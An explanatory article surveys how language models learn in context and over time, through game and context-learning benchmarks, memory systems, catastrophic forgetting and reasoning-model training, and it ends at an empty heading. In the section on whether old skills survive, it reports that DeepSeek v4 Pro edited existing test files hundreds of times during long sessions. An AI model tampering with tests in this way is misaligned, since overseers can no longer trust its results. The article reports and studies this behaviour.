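*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks. In the inner loop, which runs while the model is in use, the model adapts its internal representations to one task without changing the weights. The outer loop plausibly produces the inner one because a lot of text, such as tables and lists of translations, follows a pattern that is clear from its opening. To predict such text well, a network has to learn to pick up patterns from what came just before.

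In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show how much the context matters. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules and had agents play each one for five or ten episodes. When the software deleted the record after every episode, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.3 points higher (out of 100) in its last few episodes than in its first few. When the software kept the full record in the prompt, the gain was 16.9 points. Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1 points without the record and gained 11.4 with it.

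### Weighing two rules against three results

Many researchers understand in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. On this reading, the model's prediction behaves like an average over possible rules, and each rule counts according to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the examples:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, r) × P(r | D), summed over every rule r

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) × P(D | r)

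D stands for the examples so far, x for the new case and y for a possible answer. P(r) is the prior of rule r, its probability before any examples. P(D | r) is the probability that r would have produced those examples, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Another version of the two-button machine adds some randomness and has only two candidate rules. Under the left rule, left pays 90% of the time and right pays 10%. Under the change rule, a press pays 90% of the time if it differs from the previous one and 10% if it repeats it. The left rule starts with a probability of 80% and the change rule with 20%, perhaps because simple preferences were more common in training. The player has just pressed left and makes three more presses.

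| Press | Result | Chance of this result under the left rule | Chance under the change rule | Probability of the change rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Coin | 10% | 90% | 69% |
| Left | Coin | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| Left | Nothing | 10% | 90% | 95% |

After the first result, the change rule has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the left rule has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the change rule has 69% of the total weight. The second result was equally likely under both rules, so it doesn't change that share.

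Before these presses, the chance that another left press would be rewarded was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Afterwards it was about 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. The previous press was left in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the evidence.

A model doesn't need to contain a list of rules, or do these sums, to make predictions like this. The Bayesian reading describes how a good learner would predict, and a real model can fall short, for example by giving too little weight to a result that contradicts its first guess. Under the formula, a rule with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the examples show. So if training sets the priors, it isn't obvious that examples can teach a model anything its training excluded.

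### Learning from scratch by changing the weights

Reinforcement learning from scratch starts with random weights and no knowledge of games. The network predicts how much reward each action will bring, acts, and receives the actual reward. The training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the simplest version, which stores one estimate Q per action, the update after a reward r is:

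Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α is a small number such as 0.1. If a button always pays one coin and its estimate starts at 0, the estimate is 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two, and above 0.9 only after 22. Small steps keep one lucky result from distorting the estimate, but they make learning slow. A network that plays a video game has much more to learn, including which objects matter and which earlier actions led to a later reward.

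A language model learning in context skips most of that work because it already has general knowledge of how games tend to go, acquired from a huge amount of text. An adult who picks up a new game in a minute also relies on earlier experience, so neither has learned from little experience overall. Researchers can compare how much additional experience each needs.

### The same games, played by people and machines

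Deep reinforcement learning became well known in the 2010s, when a system called DQN reached human-level scores on Atari video games. DQN trained for a very long time on each game, so its scores were not evidence of fast learning.

*Language and Experience* (2025) tested learning speed by giving people and machines ten new games with ten lives in each. The median participant solved nine games. Double DQN, a descendant of the Atari system, didn't complete a single level. Plain language-model agents did little better, completing at most one level per game and none in seven of the ten games. Agents that received the true rules solved most games in their first life, so the hard part was finding the rules. In a game that required systematically testing combinations of objects, 25% of people were very efficient, while 40% failed to solve two levels.

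Reasoning models have since closed much of the gap. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with 32 adults on small grid games in which coloured shapes follow unstated rules. The models kept the whole history of play in their context, including their own earlier reasoning, and their weights never changed. Double DQN, by contrast, received 100,000 weight updates on every level.

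Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player needed to first win a level, then measured how far each machine's distribution of step counts was from the human one on a logarithmic scale. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical. The reasoning models scored between 0.28 and 0.65. Double DQN scored 3.07, and EfficientZero, which also learns to simulate the game and uses the simulation to plan, scored 3.22. Both needed orders of magnitude more play than people did.

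That result is striking for systems with no training on these games, but it counts only the levels that a player won. People solved 75% of their levels, while the models solved between 11% and 65% in the main results. The models also had written hints about how such games usually work, and people had only 60 seconds per level. To win a level again, people needed a median of 32 steps. The models needed 45 to 88, largely because some of them replayed their first winning route even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning.

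The games in Learn2Play Bench are harder to guess from general knowledge because many of their rules are deliberately odd. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Li and colleagues tested 11 models, including some from autumn 2026, and had people play the same games. All scores are on a common scale where higher is better:

| Player | Best episode | Average episode | Gain from early to late episodes |
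|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Top human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Only the single top human player, whom Li and colleagues picked out by peak score, reached a higher peak than any agent, although they emphasise that the top players did. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the average of the top five players on every measure in the table, and a typical player would presumably have scored lower than that average. So on these games the best models of late 2026 probably learn at least as well as a typical human player.

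Language agents learn better in some settings than in others. Li and colleagues found that agents could learn more slowly when the characters or layout changed between episodes, even though the rule stayed the same, and weaker models tended to be affected more. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), which followed people and language agents over repeated games, found that the agents' gains were noisier and less durable than people's.

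How fast a model learns depends partly on its harness. *DiG-bench* (2026) is a set of 70 text games that hide both the rules and the goal, and at least one person solved each of them on first exposure. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. In a basic harness, it won 11 games at medium reasoning effort and 19 at maximum effort. Their harness has the model write its current theory of the game as a program. The harness then runs every recorded action through the program, reports any wrong predictions, and stops a plan as soon as the game differs from the program's prediction. With this harness, the model won 19 games at medium effort and all 21 at maximum. At medium effort, it also lost 34 lives, compared with 96 in the basic harness.

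A model may fail to learn a rule in a plain conversation but succeed when software makes it check its theory against everything it has seen. Critics who compare the machines with humans are citing a lenient benchmark, though, because many people may have failed a game that one person solved on the first attempt.

### Knowledge that training could not supply

A game agent has to find the rules for itself, but in other tests the context contains the new knowledge and the model only has to absorb and use it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context learning in *CL-bench*, a benchmark of 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, such as the case law of a fictional country, the syntax of an invented programming language, a manual for a new product, or data from an experiment. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented the material, altered real material, or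 took it from obscure and very recent sources.

Dou and colleagues removed the contexts to check that models couldn't answer from memory, and the one model they tested this way solved less than 1% of the tasks. With the contexts, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2%. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. Scores were lowest, at about 11%, on tasks that required the model to discover a law or pattern in data or to work within a simulation. They were about six points higher when the context stated the rules.

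These percentages are low partly because the scoring is strict. Each task has about 17 yes-or-no requirements, and a response fails if it misses any of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If each requirement had an independent 76% chance of being met, only about 1% of tasks would pass, so the missed requirements must cluster in certain tasks.

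Zhong and colleagues also examined 281 tasks that models failed by a single requirement, and found that 75% of the missed requirements were local rules about format, order or completeness rather than facts. In one of their examples, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events, and the long context includes a rule of this kind, that a skipped event number calls for one exact warning phrase. A response that spots the missing number but leaves out the phrase is wrong.

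Models can find these rules when told to look for them. When asked to list the obligations in a context, the model covered 94% of the requirements about these rules that graders would later apply. Zhong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1 write the list before answering, then check its answer against the list and correct the answer where needed. This raised its score from 22.6% to 28.1%, the highest they report. The modest gain suggests that finding the rules is only part of the problem, since the model still has to apply them all at once.

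All ten models in the original test and GPT-5.1 date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which do well on Learn2Play Bench. The scores also measure something broader than learning. Dou and colleagues found that models often ignored relevant parts of the context, misapplied them or broke formatting instructions, and that every model did worse as the input got longer. A model could have learned the new legal code and still failed because it put its verdict in the wrong format.

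Two related benchmarks use different material. The Tencent and Fudan University teams that made CL-bench also made CL-bench Life. According to Epoch AI's page *CL-bench Life*, this companion test has 405 tasks built on everyday messages, fragmentary notes and activity records. *CLBench-V* (2026) uses charts, maps, screenshots and scanned pages, and sorts its tasks into finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. These categories make it easier to tell whether a model misread a chart or failed to learn from it.

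### Exploring freely, then answering questions

A player can win a game without understanding much of it, for example by stumbling on a route that works and repeating it. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wanted to test an agent's understanding by asking whether it builds a world model, a representation of how the environment works that lets it predict what its actions will do.

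Their protocol, WorldTest, has two phases. The agent first explores an environment with no goal and no reward, resets it as often as it likes, and decides when to stop. It knows what type of question will follow but not the details. The testers then turn the environment into a challenge:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M is the original environment, and ξ is the randomly chosen details of the question. The function τ produces an altered environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. The score depends only on what the agent does in M′, so testers don't need to inspect the agent's world model or ask for it in a particular format, and a person and a neural network can take the same test.

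AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles and a version of the strategy game Nim. In 17 of them chance plays a part. Each world has three tests, which makes 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes during play, and the agent has to say when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and nothing for a premature one.
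- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 human attempts at each problem. The human baseline was 90.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the five models in the main comparison, at 27.5%. In a later run, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on prediction, 19.8% on change detection and 55.8% on planning.

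The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Online participants vary a lot in effort, so Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of the 20 human scores on each problem to represent an engaged person. This baseline is a full score even if only five of the 20 people solve a pass-or-fail problem, whereas each model had one attempt per problem. However, the model scores include some luck, because guessing scores 17% on prediction, and an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the planning goal 40% of the time.

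Change detection is the most informative of the three tests, because a player has to know what should have happened to notice that something else did. It was also Claude Opus 4.6's worst test. The models' written reasoning suggests one cause. In the prediction task, some models recognised that what they saw contradicted the rules they had worked out earlier, but still answered by those rules. In the two-button calculation, this is like behaving as if the third result had hardly affected the change rule's 69%.

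People also reset far more often while exploring and repeated the same actions more afterwards, as one would to test a hypothesis. Warrier and colleagues think this helped but have not shown that it did.

An agent that had the true program of every environment still fell well short of the human baseline on all three tests, so poor learning explains only part of the gap. A perfect world model is not enough if the agent can't use it to plan or to work out what it can't see. The prompt also affected scores. On a subset of eight environments, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with one meant to improve on it.

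Claude Opus 4.6's successors would probably do better on AutumnBench, judging by the results of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on Learn2Play Bench. But the games in Learn2Play Bench reward a high score, and a model's scores could improve faster than its ability to notice that a rule has changed.

### Whether the examples teach anything new

Researchers disagree about how much of this is learning and how much is selection among patterns already acquired in training. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities, which can be illustrated with a robot that sorts objects into bins. An example might only determine which of two familiar routines the robot runs, left bin or right bin. It might lead the robot to combine a familiar rule about colour with a familiar rule about order. Or the robot might learn a rule from it unlike anything in its training.

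In some language tasks, examples helped models even when researchers had deliberately mislabelled them. This is evidence that the examples only select an ability the model already has. Film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" at random, for instance, couldn't teach a model what makes a review positive. But they would show that the task is to classify reviews and which two words to use, which is all a model needs if it can already judge a review.

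In other experiments, however, a network trained on many mathematical functions can infer a function it wasn't trained on when shown points from it. The variety of the training tasks seems to matter a great deal, and controlled experiments have linked greater variety to more general learning.

The Bayesian reading may explain why. Suppose a network has trained only on lines through the origin with slopes of 1, 2 and 3, and now sees points from a line with a slope of 2.8. If it has learned that only three lines exist, the evidence will push it towards 3, and it will predict 30 at x = 10 instead of 28. If it has trained on thousands of different slopes, memorising them is harder than learning to fit a line, and a network that fits lines will predict 28. A sceptic can still object that the second network has only selected a slope from the range covered in training, so the dispute is partly about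 what counts as new.

For large language models, the benchmarks rule out the simplest version of selection. If a model solves almost nothing on CL-bench without the context, it can't be retrieving stored answers when it succeeds with the context. The lunch-stealing game provides stronger evidence, because the pattern training would favour, that hard work earns promotion, leads to the wrong action.

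But even when a legal code is fictional, the idea of a legal code is familiar, as are theft, lunch and promotion. These results are strong evidence that models can combine familiar parts into rules that are new to them. Dou and colleagues take a similar view of their benchmark, which supplies new knowledge but relies on the model's own reasoning to apply it.

It is much less certain that large models can also infer a rule with no familiar parts. *In-Context Learning for Robots* proposes to test this by keeping the objects and movements the same and varying only what the system must learn from the example. The test requires knowing what was in the system's training data. Researchers can control what a small network is trained on, but a leading language model has too much training data for anyone to be sure that it doesn't include a particular rule.

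## Learning that lasts beyond the session

A language model's weights stay fixed during use, so whatever it learns in a session disappears with the context. An agent that worked out the change rule at the two-button machine on Monday has to work it out again on Tuesday, unless the rule was saved.

Burnell and colleagues would call this a failure of memory. If the agent had kept a note of the rule but went on applying it through a long run of losses after the owner changed the machine, it would be a failure of learning. They judge memory by how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately, whatever the mechanism, so a text file can count as memory if the system uses it well.

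*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes any lasting change as one update:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the harness keeps between sessions, and e for the new experience. U is the procedure that updates θ and s. Most agents in use today update only s.

### Notes, databases and summaries

The simplest store is a text file. The agent writes down a fact, a user's preference or a set of instructions, and the harness puts the file into the context of the next session. This fails when the model writes down the wrong things or relies on them too much. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an irrelevant note about an apple. Claude ignored the note, while the model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

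Agents also save programs, which can contain hidden mistakes. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, had agents solve up to 40 tasks in a single session. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 of a user's contacts. It then reused the script in later tasks, where it would miss anyone further down the list. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed too, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

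A database can hold far more than fits in the context. Software extracts facts from each session, stores them, and later fetches the few that look most relevant, usually by comparing numerical representations of the texts' meanings. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested one such system, Mem0, set to fetch ten memories at a time. Retrieval fails when the memory that matters doesn't resemble the task. A question about how much customers spent on cameras may look unrelated to a note that the database stores some amounts in cents, and an agent that misses the note will be wrong by a factor of 100.

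Compaction frees up context when a session nears its limit. The model writes a summary of its history, and the harness replaces the history with the summary. Any detail the summary omits is lost to the model. Froger and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote much less per task in long coding sessions than when it started each task with a fresh context, partly because it already knew the code. For the two tasks after each summary, its output rose from 29% to 46% of the fresh-context level, but its success rate did not improve. The model apparently used the extra output to relearn what the summary had left out.

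### Training the weights again

Developers can also store experience in the weights by training the model further and releasing a new version. The new version doesn't need to look up what it learned, because it uses the changed weights to produce every answer. But old skills depend on the same weights, so further training can erase them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, researchers demonstrated this in neural networks in 1989.

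A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. The network predicts how many coins the left button will pay on two machines. Machine A has no lamp, and left pays one coin. Machine B has a lamp that is always on, and left pays nothing. The prediction is:

payment = w₁ + w₂ × lamp

where "lamp" is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0, and the network trains on A until its prediction is right, then on B.

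| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for A (correct: 1) | Prediction for B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After further training on B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weights that fit both | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

On machine B, both weights contribute equally to the error, so training lowers both by the same amount until the prediction reaches 0. This makes the prediction for A wrong, even though some weights would fit both machines. Training doesn't favor those weights because it no longer includes any examples from A.

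Replay fixes this by mixing old examples into the new training. Each example from A pushes w₁ back up, and the weights settle at 1 and −1. But replay requires keeping the old data and training on it again. For a model that learned from trillions of examples, replay can cover only a small sample of them.

Another remedy restricts which weights may change. If w₁ stays at 1 because machine A depends on it, training on B can move only w₂, which goes to −1. A softer version adds a penalty to the training objective:

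loss on the new task + λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the weight's old value, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to old tasks, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. With each new task, more weights become important, so the network has less freedom to learn the next one.

Developers can also keep all the old weights fixed and add new ones. A third weight, used only for machine B, could take the value −1 and correct the prediction for B without affecting A. Many current methods do this by attaching small sets of extra weights to a large fixed model. The model then grows with each addition, and it needs a way to select which additions to use when nobody has labelled the task.

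### Changing the weights during use

In all these remedies, developers run the training. In test-time training, the system itself builds a training objective from the inputs it receives during use and adjusts its own weights or a special memory inside the network. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that this contributes to continual learning only when the system keeps useful adjustments for later interactions.

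Some models go further and edit their own weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes the main experiment of *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which a model studied its own failures on mathematical problems. It found a direction in its activations that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space, and edited its weights to weaken that direction. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. The improvement lasts, but the edit corrected only one general habit. An assistant that has to remember hundreds of facts about a workplace would need many edits that don't interfere with one another, so forgetting becomes a problem again.

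### Whether agents improve with experience

A rising score over a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. The best tests therefore run the same system twice, once with its memory intact and once with the memory wiped before every task.

Asawa and colleagues did this with six streams of tasks, involving a codebase, a database, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Their benchmark is separate from CL-bench, which tests learning from a supplied context. In the database stream, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and gets a higher score if it needs fewer exploratory queries. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. Halfway through, the tables and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

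Asawa and colleagues report how much of the possible improvement a system achieves:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. These are the average gains of two models with different kinds of memory:

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
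| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for the playbook and for GPT-5.4's notepad, but Mem0 tied with the full history on gain, and Claude Code's difference from it was well within the margin of error. Even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often stuck to early, mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong, which is a failure of learning rather than memory.

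In another test, adding written instructions to an agent's history did not raise its average score. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranged 500 tasks into five streams, from healthcare to mathematics, and gave agents feedback after each task. Agents that worked through a stream in order did better than agents that started fresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. In a follow-up with two models and three fields, the average reward was 0.47 when agents started fresh, 0.57 when they had the history and feedback in context, and still 0.57 when they also maintained a library of skills. The library helped with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while the plain history was often better for open-ended tasks. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than the stronger models but reused them less often.

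Much of the benefit of remembering earlier problems may be a faster start. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents short series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that remembered earlier problems were 24 points ahead of agents that started fresh, on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with substantially better solutions when it had memory. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of each agent's first working solution, memory no longer gave any agent an advantage. So memory helped the agents begin, but there is no sign that it made them better at improving a solution.

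Qin and colleagues also gave fresh agents summary cards from earlier experiments. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, cards from an unrelated series improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. The test was small and covered one series, but it suggests that some apparent transfer comes from general advice or extra prompting rather than specific lessons.

The content of the record also matters. In *AhaBench*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught models a computation on one input and tested them on another. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new cases after seeing the answer, an explanation and working code, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. In another part of the benchmark, models asked questions to solve a mystery, either with no preparation or after six other mysteries and their solutions. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 12.6 points out of 100 higher with this preparation, and it was the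 only one of five models whose gain was clearly above zero. These models can reuse a written-out method, but they are much worse at extracting one from past cases.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work, with 120 jobs of five assignments each. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second attempt. These figures are weak evidence about learning, because there was no run with the memory wiped, and a submission passed only if it met all its requirements, about 27 on average. The comparison of harnesses is more informative. The same six models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Differences in memory may explain part of that gap, though the harnesses also differ in other ways. *SCLATE*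 (2026), which compares ten models across three harnesses and several memory systems, likewise concludes that testers should evaluate the model, harness and memory together.

### Whether old skills survive

An agent whose weights stay fixed can't have catastrophic forgetting, but its accumulated history can still make it worse at tasks it could already do. Froger and colleagues tested this with ordinary tasks not designed to reward memory. They compared doing the tasks in one long session with doing each one separately. In the long session, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower on average. All three models also wrote less in the long session, by up to 60%.

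Reliability fell even where average scores stayed stable. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's average success rate fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. The share it solved at least once hardly changed, so it could still solve nearly as many tasks, but less consistently. DeepSeek also became careless, editing existing test files 542 times in the long sessions, against 56 times when it worked on the tasks separately.

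Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the benefit of old experience on the first task after conditions change, and plasticity is the improvement once feedback arrives under the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability and gained mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Stability here measures transfer to new conditions, whereas a direct test of retention would return the agent to the original conditions and check whether it still did well.

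### Whether external memory is enough

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that lasting learning is the only missing requirement for general intelligence that needs a breakthrough. Khoja also co-wrote a definition of AGI, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on its tests of long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott call using long contexts in place of memory a "capability contortion" and consider it impractical over weeks or months. They think the solution may be durable updates to the model's weights, and expect it to take an advance on the scale of the first reasoning models.

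The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar view from his experience as an employer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that no predefined set of skills is enough to automate even one job. His video editors spend months learning his taste and what his audience likes. He says a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips, but he can't coach it to get better the way he would coach a person.

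Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed when Patel interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that broad training plus learning in context might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't certain. A million tokens, the short pieces that models divide text into, would take a person days or weeks to read. He added that users of coding agents seldom complain that the agents are unfamiliar with a company's code, because the model can read it. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of much that a new employee has to learn.

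In a 2025 Interconnects post, Nathan Lambert calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that hardly anyone has given a model the full written record of their job, and that models with enough of that context will seem to learn continually. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this approach to building aeroplanes that don't flap their wings.

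The benchmarks support Amodei best on code. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked through a series of problems in the same codebase, they inspected fewer files with about the same accuracy. But when Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that agents could keep far more of their history, success on coding tasks fell below the level for separate tasks by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, but describes current windows as too short for much continual learning. The results of Froger and colleagues suggest that length is only part of the problem.

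Amodei says models get worse when developers train them on short contexts and then run them on long ones. Froger and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on office-assistant tasks that continued a long earlier session. On coding tasks, which this training didn't include, the model did 6.0 points worse in long sessions than on separate tasks. When they trained it on isolated tasks from the same data instead, the gap was 21.9 points. So developers can train a model to handle its accumulated history better and then leave the weights fixed while it works.

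That weakens the case that lasting learning must happen in the weights, but the benchmarks can't show whether it must. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested a system that updates its weights, so the poor results for external memory don't show that weight updates would do better. External memory and weight updates can also work together. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* proposes combining learning in context with learning in the weights through separate memory modules.

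Patel's video editor is a harder case than code, because much of what an editor learns may never be written down. External memory could still work if the agent asked good questions and turned each correction into a useful rule, but the models in AhaBench were bad at extracting rules from past cases. None of these benchmarks tests an agent over months of corrections from one employer. A fair test would give the agent and a new human employee the same job and feedback, and compare how much each had improved after six months.

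## Drawing inferences

An agent that has learned some facts still has to work out what follows from them. Researchers commonly distinguish four ways of doing so, which the two-button machine can illustrate:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. A press pays if it differs from the one before, and the last press was right, so left will pay.
- Induction goes from cases to a rule. Every coin so far came after a change of button, so a change always pays.
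- Abduction goes from an observation to its likeliest explanation. The machine has stopped paying whatever the player does, so it has probably run out of coins.
- Analogy applies what is true of one case to a similar case. The machine next door has the same maker, so it probably rewards changes too.

Of the four kinds of inference, only a valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. A computer can therefore check a deduction line by line, but checking an explanation or an analogy usually requires more empirical evidence.

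### How developers train reasoning models

Developers start with an ordinary language model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a checker marks the final answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

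*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version of this in detail. Each attempt gets a score, called its advantage, that compares it with the other attempts at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

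A model can learn to reason without being shown how. DeepSeek trained one without any worked solutions, using a reward that depended on the final answer and the layout. During training, the model began to write longer answers and recheck its own steps, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Because the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, a flawed argument that happened to reach the right answer received the same reward as a sound one.

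A reasoning model uses much more computation on each question than a model that answers directly, because every extra piece of text it generates takes another pass through the network. Developers can use still more by having the model try several times. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If a checker can recognise a right answer, only one attempt needs to be right, and the chance that at least one of the five is right is 99%. This is one reason extra computation helps so much in mathematics and programming.

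Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) measured both effects in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, using 2,417 questions that each require combining several facts. They had the model Llama-3.1-70B answer each question ten times and took its most common answer. It got 46.2% exactly right when it answered directly and 57.2% when it wrote out its reasoning first. When it wrote out its reasoning only once and also had to state its confidence, it got 48.7%.

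### Scores on hard questions and new puzzles

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 in independent testing on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

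These scores don't measure inference alone. Many of the questions also require specialist knowledge, some of which a model with tools may be able to look up.

ARC-AGI-2 is a purer test of induction. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

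Much smaller systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on a hidden set of these puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Competing systems run without internet access, so they can't look up solutions.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several agents work separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs that might transform the grids. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Testing partly checks the agents' induction. It rules out any program that gets an example pair wrong, but a program that fits all the examples can still be wrong about the new grid. Frieder attributes the result to many choices of design, training and hardware use rather than to one component.

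In mathematics, where deduction matters most, contest problems no longer separate the best models. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 55% on RiemannBench, which covers research topics, up from 34% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means they wrote the known proof in a language that a computer can check.

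### Two mathematical results from autumn 2026

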